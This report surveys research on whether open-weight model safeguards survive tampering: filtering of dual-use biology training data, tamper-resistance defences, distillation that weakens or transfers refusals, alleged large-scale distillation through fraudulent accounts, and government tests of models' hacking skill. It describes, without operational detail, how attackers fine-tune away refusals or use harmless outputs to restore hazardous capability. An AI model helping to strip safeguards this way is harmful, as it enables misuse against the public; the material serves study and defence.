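The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The team trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, it removed text about dual-use biology, which is research that could help either medicine or a weapons programme.

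The filter used a list of keywords to flag suspect documents. Its strict version discarded all of them, about 8 per cent of the main training text. A milder version passed some flagged documents to a small AI classifier and kept those the classifier judged harmless. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, common sense and reading, but much worse on weapons-related biology, where they did no better than chance when the questions offered no list of choices to compare. Removing the list matters because WMDP's answers are easy to guess. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of its biology questions right, only 9 percentage points below the smallest Llama model's score of 55 per cent. The safety gap probably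 widens with model size by more than the multiplication suggests.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed. The models substantially resisted relearning throughout, more than ten times as long as models protected only after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore any of the knowledge, although it quickly undid "circuit breaking", a defence that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful topics.

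The filter's keywords came from the same WMDP document collection that the team later used for the attack, so the filter closely matched the test. A real developer would have to guess which subjects to remove, and might do worse on a danger nobody had listed.

The team also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping this would be harder to correct than ignorance. The approach did not clearly help, and sometimes the models' scores on the dangerous subjects went up.

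#### Is 10,000 steps enough?

The team admits that 10,000 steps is not very much. The 305 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the original training data, and four such attacks took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the safeguard costs less than $100 for an attacker who has suitable data and knows how to train a model. An attacker who can run 100 steps could probably run thousands.

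The data may be harder to get than the computing power. The WMDP exams and documents, a fairly harmless research stand-in for real weapons material, cost more than $200,000 to produce. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good material on real weapons could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. These requirements could stop a lone amateur but would be a small obstacle for a state. But nobody has measured how good the material has to be, and a cheap, badly chosen collection might be enough.

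#### Supplying the missing information

A model can use information that it never learned if the user includes it in the request. To test this, the team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when they were given the relevant summary. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two defences work better together. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

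O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right document could simply read it, which limits how much the model adds. This is convincing for a single fact in a single summary, but less so for a long project, where the hard part is knowing what to look for and how the pieces fit together. Human experts search their own field better than beginners do, and the same may be true of AI models. If so, a filtered model would remain a poor assistant even with access to the web. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models when they wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

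#### Which dangers filtering suits

Filtering works best on precise technical knowledge that a model can learn only from a small part of its training text. A model needs no special facts to be abusive, however, and can pick up insults almost anywhere. Two earlier studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss found that filtering out toxic or harmful text sometimes made models easier to trick. The studies suggested that a model may have to learn what abuse looks like before it can reliably avoid it. O'Brien's team thinks this explanation holds for habits such as rudeness or compliance, but not for scientific facts.

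Some scientific subjects are also harder to filter than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the existing studies that removing an entire field can give lasting protection, while removing a narrow topic within one does not seem to. Computer hacking is especially awkward to filter because defenders need much the same knowledge to repair a system as attackers need to break into it, so a thorough filter would take a useful tool away from defenders. How the filtering is done also matters, since another team found it ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

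### Training a model to resist tampering

TAR is one of a growing number of defences that developers apply to a finished model in the hope that its refusals will survive later training. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) reviews fifteen of them. Twelve are meant to make harmful training ineffective, for example by simulating attacks in advance and adjusting the model until the attacks make little progress. The other three are meant to make harmful training ruin the model, so that the attacker gets one that complies but can do nothing well.

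All fifteen defences depend on an assumption about the attacker, such as a short attack or a small change to the weights. The developer has to choose a defence before release, but the attacker can see the result before deciding how long to train. Zloczower and colleagues tested the simplest way to exploit this, which is to train for longer. They applied six of the defences to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and continued the same harmful training for 3,375 steps.

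Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs on defended models, by an average of 0.37 on StrongREJECT's 0-to-1 scale. In the most intensive runs on Llama-3.1, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. The team concludes that most of the defences delay an attack but do not prevent it. The delay was often slight, since harmfulness usually began to rise within the first third of training, at about the same stage as in undefended models.

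A defence called VAA was a partial exception. It kept the Zephyr model's harmfulness score below 0.07 in every run, but the defended model answered only 42.5 per cent of the capability questions correctly before the attack, compared with 66.4 per cent for ordinary Zephyr. On another model, Qwen3-8B, the most intensive attack raised the harmfulness score under VAA to 0.24 by the end, while the capability score fell from 45.5 to 25.5 per cent. Such low capability might make both models unappealing to attackers and legitimate users.

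The team ran each attack once per setting, with one set of harmful examples, so small differences between defences mean little. Its scores can't be compared directly with TamperBench's because the questions were different. Even so, the two groups tested partly different defences and models, and neither found a method that reliably preserved both refusals and ability, so it would take a very good new defence to change that conclusion.

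### Later tests of data filtering

Filtering has done better than tamper-resistant training in most later tests, although its advantage looks less secure than it did in 2025. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared filtering with unlearning, using medical text as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. In models of 1.8 billion parameters, restoring medical knowledge took 1.5 times as much text after filtering out whole documents as after unlearning, and 13 times as much after filtering out individual tokens. The advantage over unlearning grew with model size.

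The figure for whole documents is much smaller than the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, which also removed whole documents. The two studies used different subjects, models and competing methods, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. Anyone planning to rely on filtering should probably not assume a tenfold advantage.

Maiwald's team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio, studied specialised biological models. A protein language model learns from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, and scientists use it to predict, for instance, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers commonly release such models with open weights. The team trained models of up to 3 billion parameters, leaving viral proteins out of the training data for some of them.

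The filter was selective and more effective in larger models. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36 per cent as much as unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much on other proteins. Most of the loss was in one family of viruses, and filtering made almost no difference for some others. Further training restored the lost ability for about $80 of computing at most, though it slightly reduced performance on non-viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues call the safeguard moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest computing and the relevant data.

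Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) raise a more fundamental objection in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They prove that the absence of information from a model does not by itself guarantee that the model will be slow to learn it. Learning speed also depends on how the model's weights are arranged, and two models that give identical answers can learn at very different speeds.

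Rosati and colleagues then re-tested the *Deep Ignorance* models. After a preliminary change that took little computation and left its answers the same, the filtered model learned its training questions about as well as the unfiltered one. A similar change to the unfiltered model made it learn more slowly than the filtered one. They suggest that filtering may provide little or no resistance to an attacker who makes the first kind of change.

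That goes further than the experiment supports. Each run lasted 293 steps, far fewer than the original 10,000. On questions the models had not seen in training, which are a better measure of usable knowledge, the altered filtered model scored 54 per cent and the unfiltered one 60 per cent. With only three runs of each, that difference could be due to chance or to what remains of the safeguard. According to the paper, the result limits the guarantees a developer can give but does not make filtering useless. At the least, a developer can no longer cite 10,000 steps as the minimum that every attacker would need.

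Researchers are developing stronger versions of data filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and also periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting it. In a model with 1 billion parameters, matching an unfiltered model's performance on medical text took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as it did after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the *Deep Ignorance* models, an attack costing less than $100 would cost up to $2,000. This would discourage some people, but few who had already spent tens of thousands of dollars on data.

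### What remains unmeasured

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems with open-weight models, many of which concern measurement. They observe that designers often report defences that withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers test defences applied after training, the best ones withstand several hundred steps. Some of the same people worked on *Deep Ignorance*, whose main result also came from attacks run by the defence's own designers. Ideally, an outside group would repeat those attacks at full length, with the preliminary change that Rosati's team used.

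Researchers have mostly tested fine-tuning. People can also compress a model, merge it with another, or train a new model on its outputs, and researchers have not yet tried many of these changes against models built to resist tampering. They also know little about how well filters work in other languages or on images. It is also unclear whether a capable model could work out dangerous facts from harmless text that a filter lets through. This last risk would probably grow as models improve. The largest model in any of these tests, Llama-3.1-405B, dates from 2024.

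Developers publish very little about whether their safeguards withstand tampering. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language-model families released in 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, often in a few sentences, and none mentioned training against tampering. Only OpenAI reported testing a version of its model, gpt-oss, that had been fine-tuned to cause harm. Companies may have done work that they did not publish.

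### Who would remove the safeguards, and whether harm follows

The attackers in these experiments are researchers with good hardware, suitable data and time for repeated attempts. They can remove the safeguards, often cheaply, but laboratory tests cannot show how many people with bad intentions have the skill to do so or would make the effort.

The number of people who can remove a safeguard may matter less than it seems, because one skilled person can alter a model and publish it. Suppose that 1,000 people want to misuse a model and ten of them know how to remove its refusals. The safeguard still stops the other 990 if those ten keep their altered models private, but it may stop nobody if one of them publishes. Thousands of altered text models are already available, so the second case is closer to reality for ordinary refusals. For models trained on filtered data, the outcome would depend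 on whether anyone had collected the missing data and shared the resulting model.

Whether harm follows depends a great deal on the kind of harm. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as answers, and a multiple-choice exam measures only the answers. A fair test would also compare what that person could learn from the altered model with what they could learn from a search engine, a textbook or a hosted model that doesn't always refuse. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear how much more risk open-weight models pose than closed ones.

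When a model generates sexual images of children, the output is itself the harm, and the user needs no laboratory or rare material. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making such synthetic images. That evidence came from investigators who examined what offenders were using, and tests of whether models refuse requests could not have provided it.

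## What passes on when one AI model is trained on another's outputs

Keeping a model's weights private stops other people from tampering with them, but customers still receive the model's answers, and a rival can use those answers to train its own model. Developers call this distillation. The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the one that learns from them is the student. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

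DJI drones were sold with flight limits, but a developer who trains a model on another model's answers gets only the answers. The new model can therefore acquire a safeguard only by learning it from them.

### How distillation works

The distiller collects prompts that require the skill it wants, such as repairing faulty code, and sends them to the teacher model. The distiller then throws out the bad answers and fine-tunes the student model to produce the rest. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that "distillation" once had a narrower meaning: training the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next words. Those probabilities carry more information than the finished text, but a company that hosts a model can withhold them.

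In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, mentions the project and cites a former Alibaba engineer, who says the approach is attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it.

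The student model is unlikely to learn to refuse requests from the teacher's outputs. Someone who wants a coding assistant asks the teacher for code, which there is seldom reason to refuse, and will probably discard any refusals as useless. The training data therefore contains thousands of completed tasks and hardly any refusals. The supplier's filters and account checks do not transfer to the student at all.

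The student model may still refuse harmful requests, because many developers start with a model that has already been trained to refuse them. Its behavior then depends on whether those refusals persist after it is trained on the other model's outputs.

### Harmless lessons can weaken a student's refusals

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested this with three pairs of open-weight models. Each pair had a teacher of 7 to 9 billion parameters and a student of 2 to 3 billion from the same family (Llama, Gemma or Qwen), and all the models had refusal training. The students learned from a standard set of about 15,000 everyday instructions, partly by copying the set's answers and partly by matching the teacher's probabilities.

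The team also varied the format of the training text. Chatbots normally receive text with special markers that show where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. Some students trained on text with these markers and others on plain text, but every student took the safety tests in the normal chat format. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on the two tests with the largest changes.

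| Student | Test | Before distillation | After plain-text lessons | After chat-format lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12 | 30 | 40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 27 | 27 | 31 |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 12 | 14 | 20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16 | 19 | 51 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | HarmBench | 18 | 18 | 31 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36 | 35 | 41 |

The plain format weakened refusals less, but the student models also learned less from it. Gemma's score for following ordinary instructions rose from 22 to 30 with the chat format and only to 24 without it. A developer who cares mainly about ability would therefore choose the chat format, even though it weakens refusals more.

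Distillation may not weaken safeguards much more than other fine-tuning does. When the team fine-tuned the students on the same instructions without a teacher, Gemma reached 53 per cent on SORRY-Bench and Qwen 32 per cent on HarmBench, about the same as with a teacher. Only Llama did clearly worse with a teacher on its worst test, at 40 per cent compared with 23 per cent without one. For Gemma and Qwen, the largest rises look like the ordinary effect of further training, which Hossain and colleagues also found when they trained models on harmless material.

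The damage seems to depend on how the teacher's and student's formats are combined. Budathoki and colleagues attribute it mainly to the student's format, but their own figures fit that explanation poorly. When the student used the chat format and the teacher did not, Gemma's SORRY-Bench figure was 18 per cent, compared with 51 per cent when both used it. A distiller could not easily predict the effect of a given combination without repeating the safety tests.

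### A teacher that has lost its own safeguards

People can also distil an open-weight model whose refusals someone has already removed. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested whether using only such a model's answers to harmless questions makes this safe. They altered a teacher model's internal workings, at five different strengths, so that it refused less, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the teacher's answers to as many as 1,000 harmless prompts.

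At the strongest setting, the Qwen2.5-7B teacher complied with 92 of 100 harmful requests, up from 4 before it was altered. A student trained on its outputs complied with 60, while a student of the unaltered teacher complied with 6. This 54-point difference between the students was 61 per cent of the teacher's 88-point rise, although nothing in the training data was openly harmful.

With Llama-2-7B, by contrast, the students stayed almost as safe as before until the teacher was complying with most harmful requests, and then took on 25 to 32 per cent of the teacher's loss of refusals. The higher figure is doubtful because 19 per cent of that teacher's replies to the test requests were garbled. The team also ran no comparison with a teacher disturbed in some random way, so the study cannot prove that the loss of refusals specifically passed to the student.

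This result matters most to people who distil one member of a model family into another. Earlier work that König and colleagues cite suggests that such hidden transfer may fail between models with different origins. We can therefore infer little from the result about a Chinese company that trains its own model on answers from Claude, also because Claude still has its refusals. But the students of the unaltered teachers, which are relevant to ordinary distillation, complied with only one or two more harmful requests than their teachers. Brief training on harmless examples therefore does not always weaken a model's refusals much.

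### Passing on refusals deliberately

If ordinary training examples contain too few refusals, an obvious remedy is to collect some. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, because models often refuse less reliably in languages other than English. They gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 unsafe prompts in ten languages and trained three open-weight student models on its replies.

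All three students then gave unsafe answers more often on a separate test of 3,150 prompts. The rate rose from 5.0 to 21.6 per cent for Gemma-2-2B, from 5.7 to 8.3 per cent for Qwen3-8B, and from 12.5 to 13.9 per cent for Llama-3-8B. The teacher's rate was 3.1 per cent. When the team repeated the training, the rates for Gemma and Qwen rose again, but the change in Llama's rate could have been due to chance.

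The replies may have been too subtle for the students. An AI judge classed 57 per cent of them as simple refusals and 33 per cent as borderline, such as a careful discussion of a controversial historical event. A small model could learn from the borderline replies to engage with dangerous prompts without learning the care that made the teacher's replies safe. Removing the borderline examples reduced or reversed the damage, which supports this explanation. But the students' scores on a mathematics test also fell by 5 to 8 points after the original training, so the training seems to have harmed them more generally.

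*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) had much better results with far less material. The teacher was a copy of the student, altered to refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The student then wrote its own replies to 100 harmful prompts. Training moved the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's only for 50 tokens closely associated with refusing, which left most of its other behaviour unchanged.

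Across seven safety tests, the average rate of harmful replies from Qwen2.5-7B fell from 4.6 to 1.5 per cent. The rate for Llama-3-8B fell only from 3.8 to 3.5 per cent. None of the four models in the study lost as much as one point of general ability on average.

The method requires access to the teacher's internal workings and probabilities. A rival who queries Claude or ChatGPT does not have that access, but it can make a refusing teacher from its own model instead. Li and colleagues did not test whether their method restores refusals in a student that has been distilled from a stronger model. If it does, a developer can cheaply add refusals after distillation, and a distilled model that lacks them does so at least as much because of its developer's choice as because of the distillation.

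### Dangerous skill from harmless answers

Distillation can also undermine a safeguard that is still working. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), including researchers from Anthropic, showed that fine-tuning an open-weight model on harmless answers from a well-protected model can make it better at hazardous chemistry. Before the fine-tuning, the open-weight models no longer refused harmful requests but knew too little chemistry to be of much use.

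The main measure was the share of a performance gap that the training closed:

share recovered = (score after training − score before) ÷ (stronger model's score − score before)

Suppose the open model scored 2 before training, the stronger model scored 4, and training raised the open model to 2.8. The open model would have recovered 40 per cent of the gap. In the experiment, Llama 3.3 70B recovered about 39 per cent of the gap between itself and an unrestricted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training on chemistry textbooks, or on the open model's own answers, recovered much less.

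An AI judge produced the scores by comparing written instructions with reference answers on eight tasks. Human experts agreed with its preferences 88 per cent of the time, but it caught only about half of the errors the team had planted. The 40 per cent figure also measures the quality of the written instructions, not how close someone with the trained model is to having a weapon.

Dombrowski and colleagues estimate dangerous capability as compliance multiplied by accuracy, which helps explain the result. Tampering had raised the open model's compliance, and distillation then raised its accuracy. The supplier of the stronger model had no control over the tampering, and none of that model's answers was dangerous on its own.

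This is a serious problem for safeguards that check one answer at a time. Such safeguards still helped, since training on openly harmful answers closed 51 per cent of the gap, compared with 34 per cent for similar harmless material. But they help less as teacher models improve. Harmless answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus closed 71 per cent of the original gap, more than the older model's harmful answers did. A supplier that withheld all such harmless answers would have to turn away many ordinary chemists and students.

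Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that suppliers could vet people who want advanced scientific help, or check customers' identities. Suppliers can also look for patterns across many requests. These are all supplier-held safeguards that depend on knowing who is behind an account.

### What Anthropic and the US agencies allege

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000, or about 1 per cent of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. The companies mostly wanted help with coding, reasoning and using software tools.

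Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. According to the company, the laboratories bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic closed. Accounts on a company's servers, like DJI's drones, have proved fairly easy to resell.

Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. It caught MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

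Other American companies made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a congressional committee that it had seen signs of continuing attempts by DeepSeek, Defense One (2026) reported. Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. Anthropic then accused Alibaba of a campaign that, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, involved 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. If that is right, this campaign of about six weeks was larger than the three earlier ones combined, and it came after Anthropic had announced stronger detection and account checks.

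In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named the same four companies as well as StepFun and Z.AI. It called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy and said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

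Some of the advisory's dates are wrong as written. It says that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025. R1 dates from early 2025, before either of them. Later versions of V3 might explain part of the discrepancy.

The agencies also advise AI companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect malicious distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) objects that if a company wrongly suspected an ordinary customer, that customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

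### The Chinese replies

A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment. At private meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, a US official told Reuters. The official said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

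Distillation is standard practice and not illegal in itself, but that does not rebut the charge about fraudulent accounts. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for industry, but that government documents do not instruct companies to distil American models.

There is strong evidence that Chinese developers queried American models on a large scale. Several companies and agencies report it, and Chinese researchers have described similar, smaller projects in their own publications. Outsiders can be less certain of the exact counts and which companies were responsible, because they cannot inspect the account records.

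### How much capability moved

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a student model learned. DeepSeek sometimes asked Claude to grade answers rather than write them, and a model can learn more from a few thousand well-chosen examples than from a million carelessly chosen ones. Just Security notes that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside and probably varies by skill and laboratory.

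A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and listed engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that answers from leading models help start a student model's reasoning but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

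Both sides have an interest in the answer. Anthropic supports controls on chip exports to China, and it uses distillation to argue that Chinese companies' rapid progress does not show that the controls have failed. The Chinese companies would prefer credit for their own engineering. The White House's April 2026 memorandum on distillation is more restrained than the official Reuters interviewed. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum on adversarial distillation* summarises the memorandum as saying that distilled models do not fully replicate the originals but perform comparably on select tests at lower cost.

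This uncertainty affects the case for careful development. Distillation lets followers learn from a leader that publishes neither its weights nor its methods, so a leader can speed up the field even if it keeps its model on its own servers. But the leader's restraint may not slow followers much. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, notes that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so a developer may not need Claude or GPT.

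### Whether distillation explains missing safeguards

Anthropic says that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* says that they "may not retain" them. This is a reasonable expectation given how distillation works, but Anthropic's post reports no tests of these models. Its claim that protections are "stripped out entirely" is also misleading if it suggests that the student model once had Claude's refusals, because it never did. The student's developer could also train it to refuse requests.

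DeepSeek's requests suggest that distillers add the restrictions they want. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to write acceptable alternatives to politically sensitive questions, including ones about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to steer away from censored subjects. A company that makes this effort for censorship could also make it to stop its models from helping with weapons.

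Government tests of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models can measure how often the finished models refuse requests, but not why they comply with harmful ones. A model might comply because training on harmless data weakened its refusals, because its developer put little work into them, or because it never had any. Separating these causes would require testing a model before and after distillation, and again after its refusal training. Only the companies that built the models are likely to have those intermediate versions.

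## Hacking tools and AI models built for defenders, and what followed

People who defend computer systems often test them by attacking them, so they want much the same software as criminals. Suppliers usually try to control who gets it. Cobalt Strike, a program that imitates an intruder, is an older test of how well such controls work. In April 2026 Anthropic also restricted access, giving its best hacking model only to selected defenders. By September anyone could download a Chinese model with many of the same abilities.

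### Cobalt Strike

Security teams use Cobalt Strike, a program dating from 2012, to imitate a real intruder once they are inside a client's network, for example by moving between computers and collecting passwords. Fortra, which bought the product in 2020, vets its customers and restricts what they may do with it, and export controls also apply. Criminals got around these safeguards by cracking older versions, disabling the checks that stop unlicensed use. Others then downloaded the pirated copies from illegal marketplaces, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*.

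Criminals used cracked copies of the tool to spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) linked the types of ransomware spread this way to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. These attacks delayed diagnoses and chemotherapy. Attackers also used cracked copies against Ireland's health service and the government of Costa Rica. Vetting had failed to keep the tool from criminals, although nobody knows how many of the attacks would have happened with another tool.

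On 31 March 2023 a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share security information, to disrupt the servers behind the cracked copies. Two years later, Fortra reported in *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* that the number of unauthorised copies it observed had fallen by 80 per cent. The partners had seized more than 200 internet domains. The average time from detecting an unauthorised server to shutting it down had dropped to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. In a separate police operation in July 2024, investigators flagged 690 internet addresses in 27 countries, and service providers took down 593 of them, or 86 per cent.

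The 80 per cent figure comes from Fortra alone, and the announcement doesn't give the starting number or explain how copies were counted. A fall in observed copies could also mean that criminals had hidden them better or switched to another tool. The 593 addresses are firmer evidence because police forces from several countries took part, but criminals can rent new addresses. Neither figure measures whether ransomware attacks became less common.

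Still, enforcement probably did make the cracked copies harder to use, because Cobalt Strike needs a server to control the computers it has infected. Investigators can find that server and ask the hosting company to shut it down. They had the most success in the United States. A Fortra executive told Cybersecurity Dive that the seized domains were generally under US jurisdiction. The campaign also came late, eleven years after the tool appeared. It would be much harder to repeat against a misused open-weight AI model, because someone running the model on private computers need not expose a server like this.

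### Anthropic gives defenders a head start

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone misuse the software, and an exploit is code or input that takes advantage of the flaw. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had autonomously found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

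Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models before long, so it did not offer Mythos Preview to the public. It gave selected organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could repair their software before such models spread. This was an attempt to use what Pilz and colleagues call the critical period. The programme relied on supplier-held safeguards, because Anthropic chose the users and kept the weights.

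On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, and that only vetted organisations could use it. Anthropic could therefore sell the model's other abilities widely without offering everyone its full hacking skill.

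On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported on 23 June that officials were still debating how to release them. A week earlier, the Chinese company Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.2, then probably the most capable open-weight model in the world.

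### How large the jump was

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and treated finding vulnerabilities and building exploits as separate skills, since an attacker needs both.

For exploits, the research group combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the earlier scepticism came from tests in which an unfinished version of Mythos Preview performed very close to GPT-5.5.

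The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was more ambiguous. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The developers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners over their code. Mythos Preview found one additional vulnerability, which was minor, and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more impressed and compared the model with elite human researchers.

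Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at building exploits, but that its practical advantage in finding vulnerabilities was unclear. If so, restricting the model kept attackers from a better tool for exploiting vulnerabilities but did little to stop them from finding vulnerabilities with models they already had.

### How governments test a model's hacking skill

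The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests leading Chinese models. Two of the tests it has used, one of them with AISI, show fairly concretely how far followers have progressed.

ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw. It must then build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark checks for 16 achievements, which range from crashing the program, through reading and changing its memory, to running any code the attacker chooses. The score is the percentage of these achievements that the model reaches across the 41 vulnerabilities.

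"The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers. It has 32 steps, each dependent on earlier ones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network. The simulation has no human defenders or defensive software, does not penalise actions that would set off an alarm, and can always be completed. A model that completes it could probably attack a small, badly defended company by itself once inside the network, but might do much worse against a well-defended one.

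### What the official tests found

CAISI's earlier tests found Chinese models well behind American ones. In September 2025, it reported that the best American model it had tested solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Two months later, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI found that it solved 40 per cent of the tasks in the Cybench hacking test, compared with 73.5 per cent for GPT-5.

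CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the model with the strongest American ones. The table gives each model's percentage score on ExploitBench and on CTF-Archive, a set of "capture the flag" puzzles in which the model must break into a system to find hidden text.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
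| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports a score of 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. (GLM-5.2's score differs slightly from the one in the table because results vary between test runs.) However, Kimi K3 never gained full control over what code V8 would run, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. Kimi K3's score therefore came entirely from intermediate steps and overstates how useful its results would be to an attacker.

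In the network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models in earlier testing had completed it in six and seven out of ten. An attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success, so the models may differ less in what they eventually let an attacker do than the averages suggest. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert someone.

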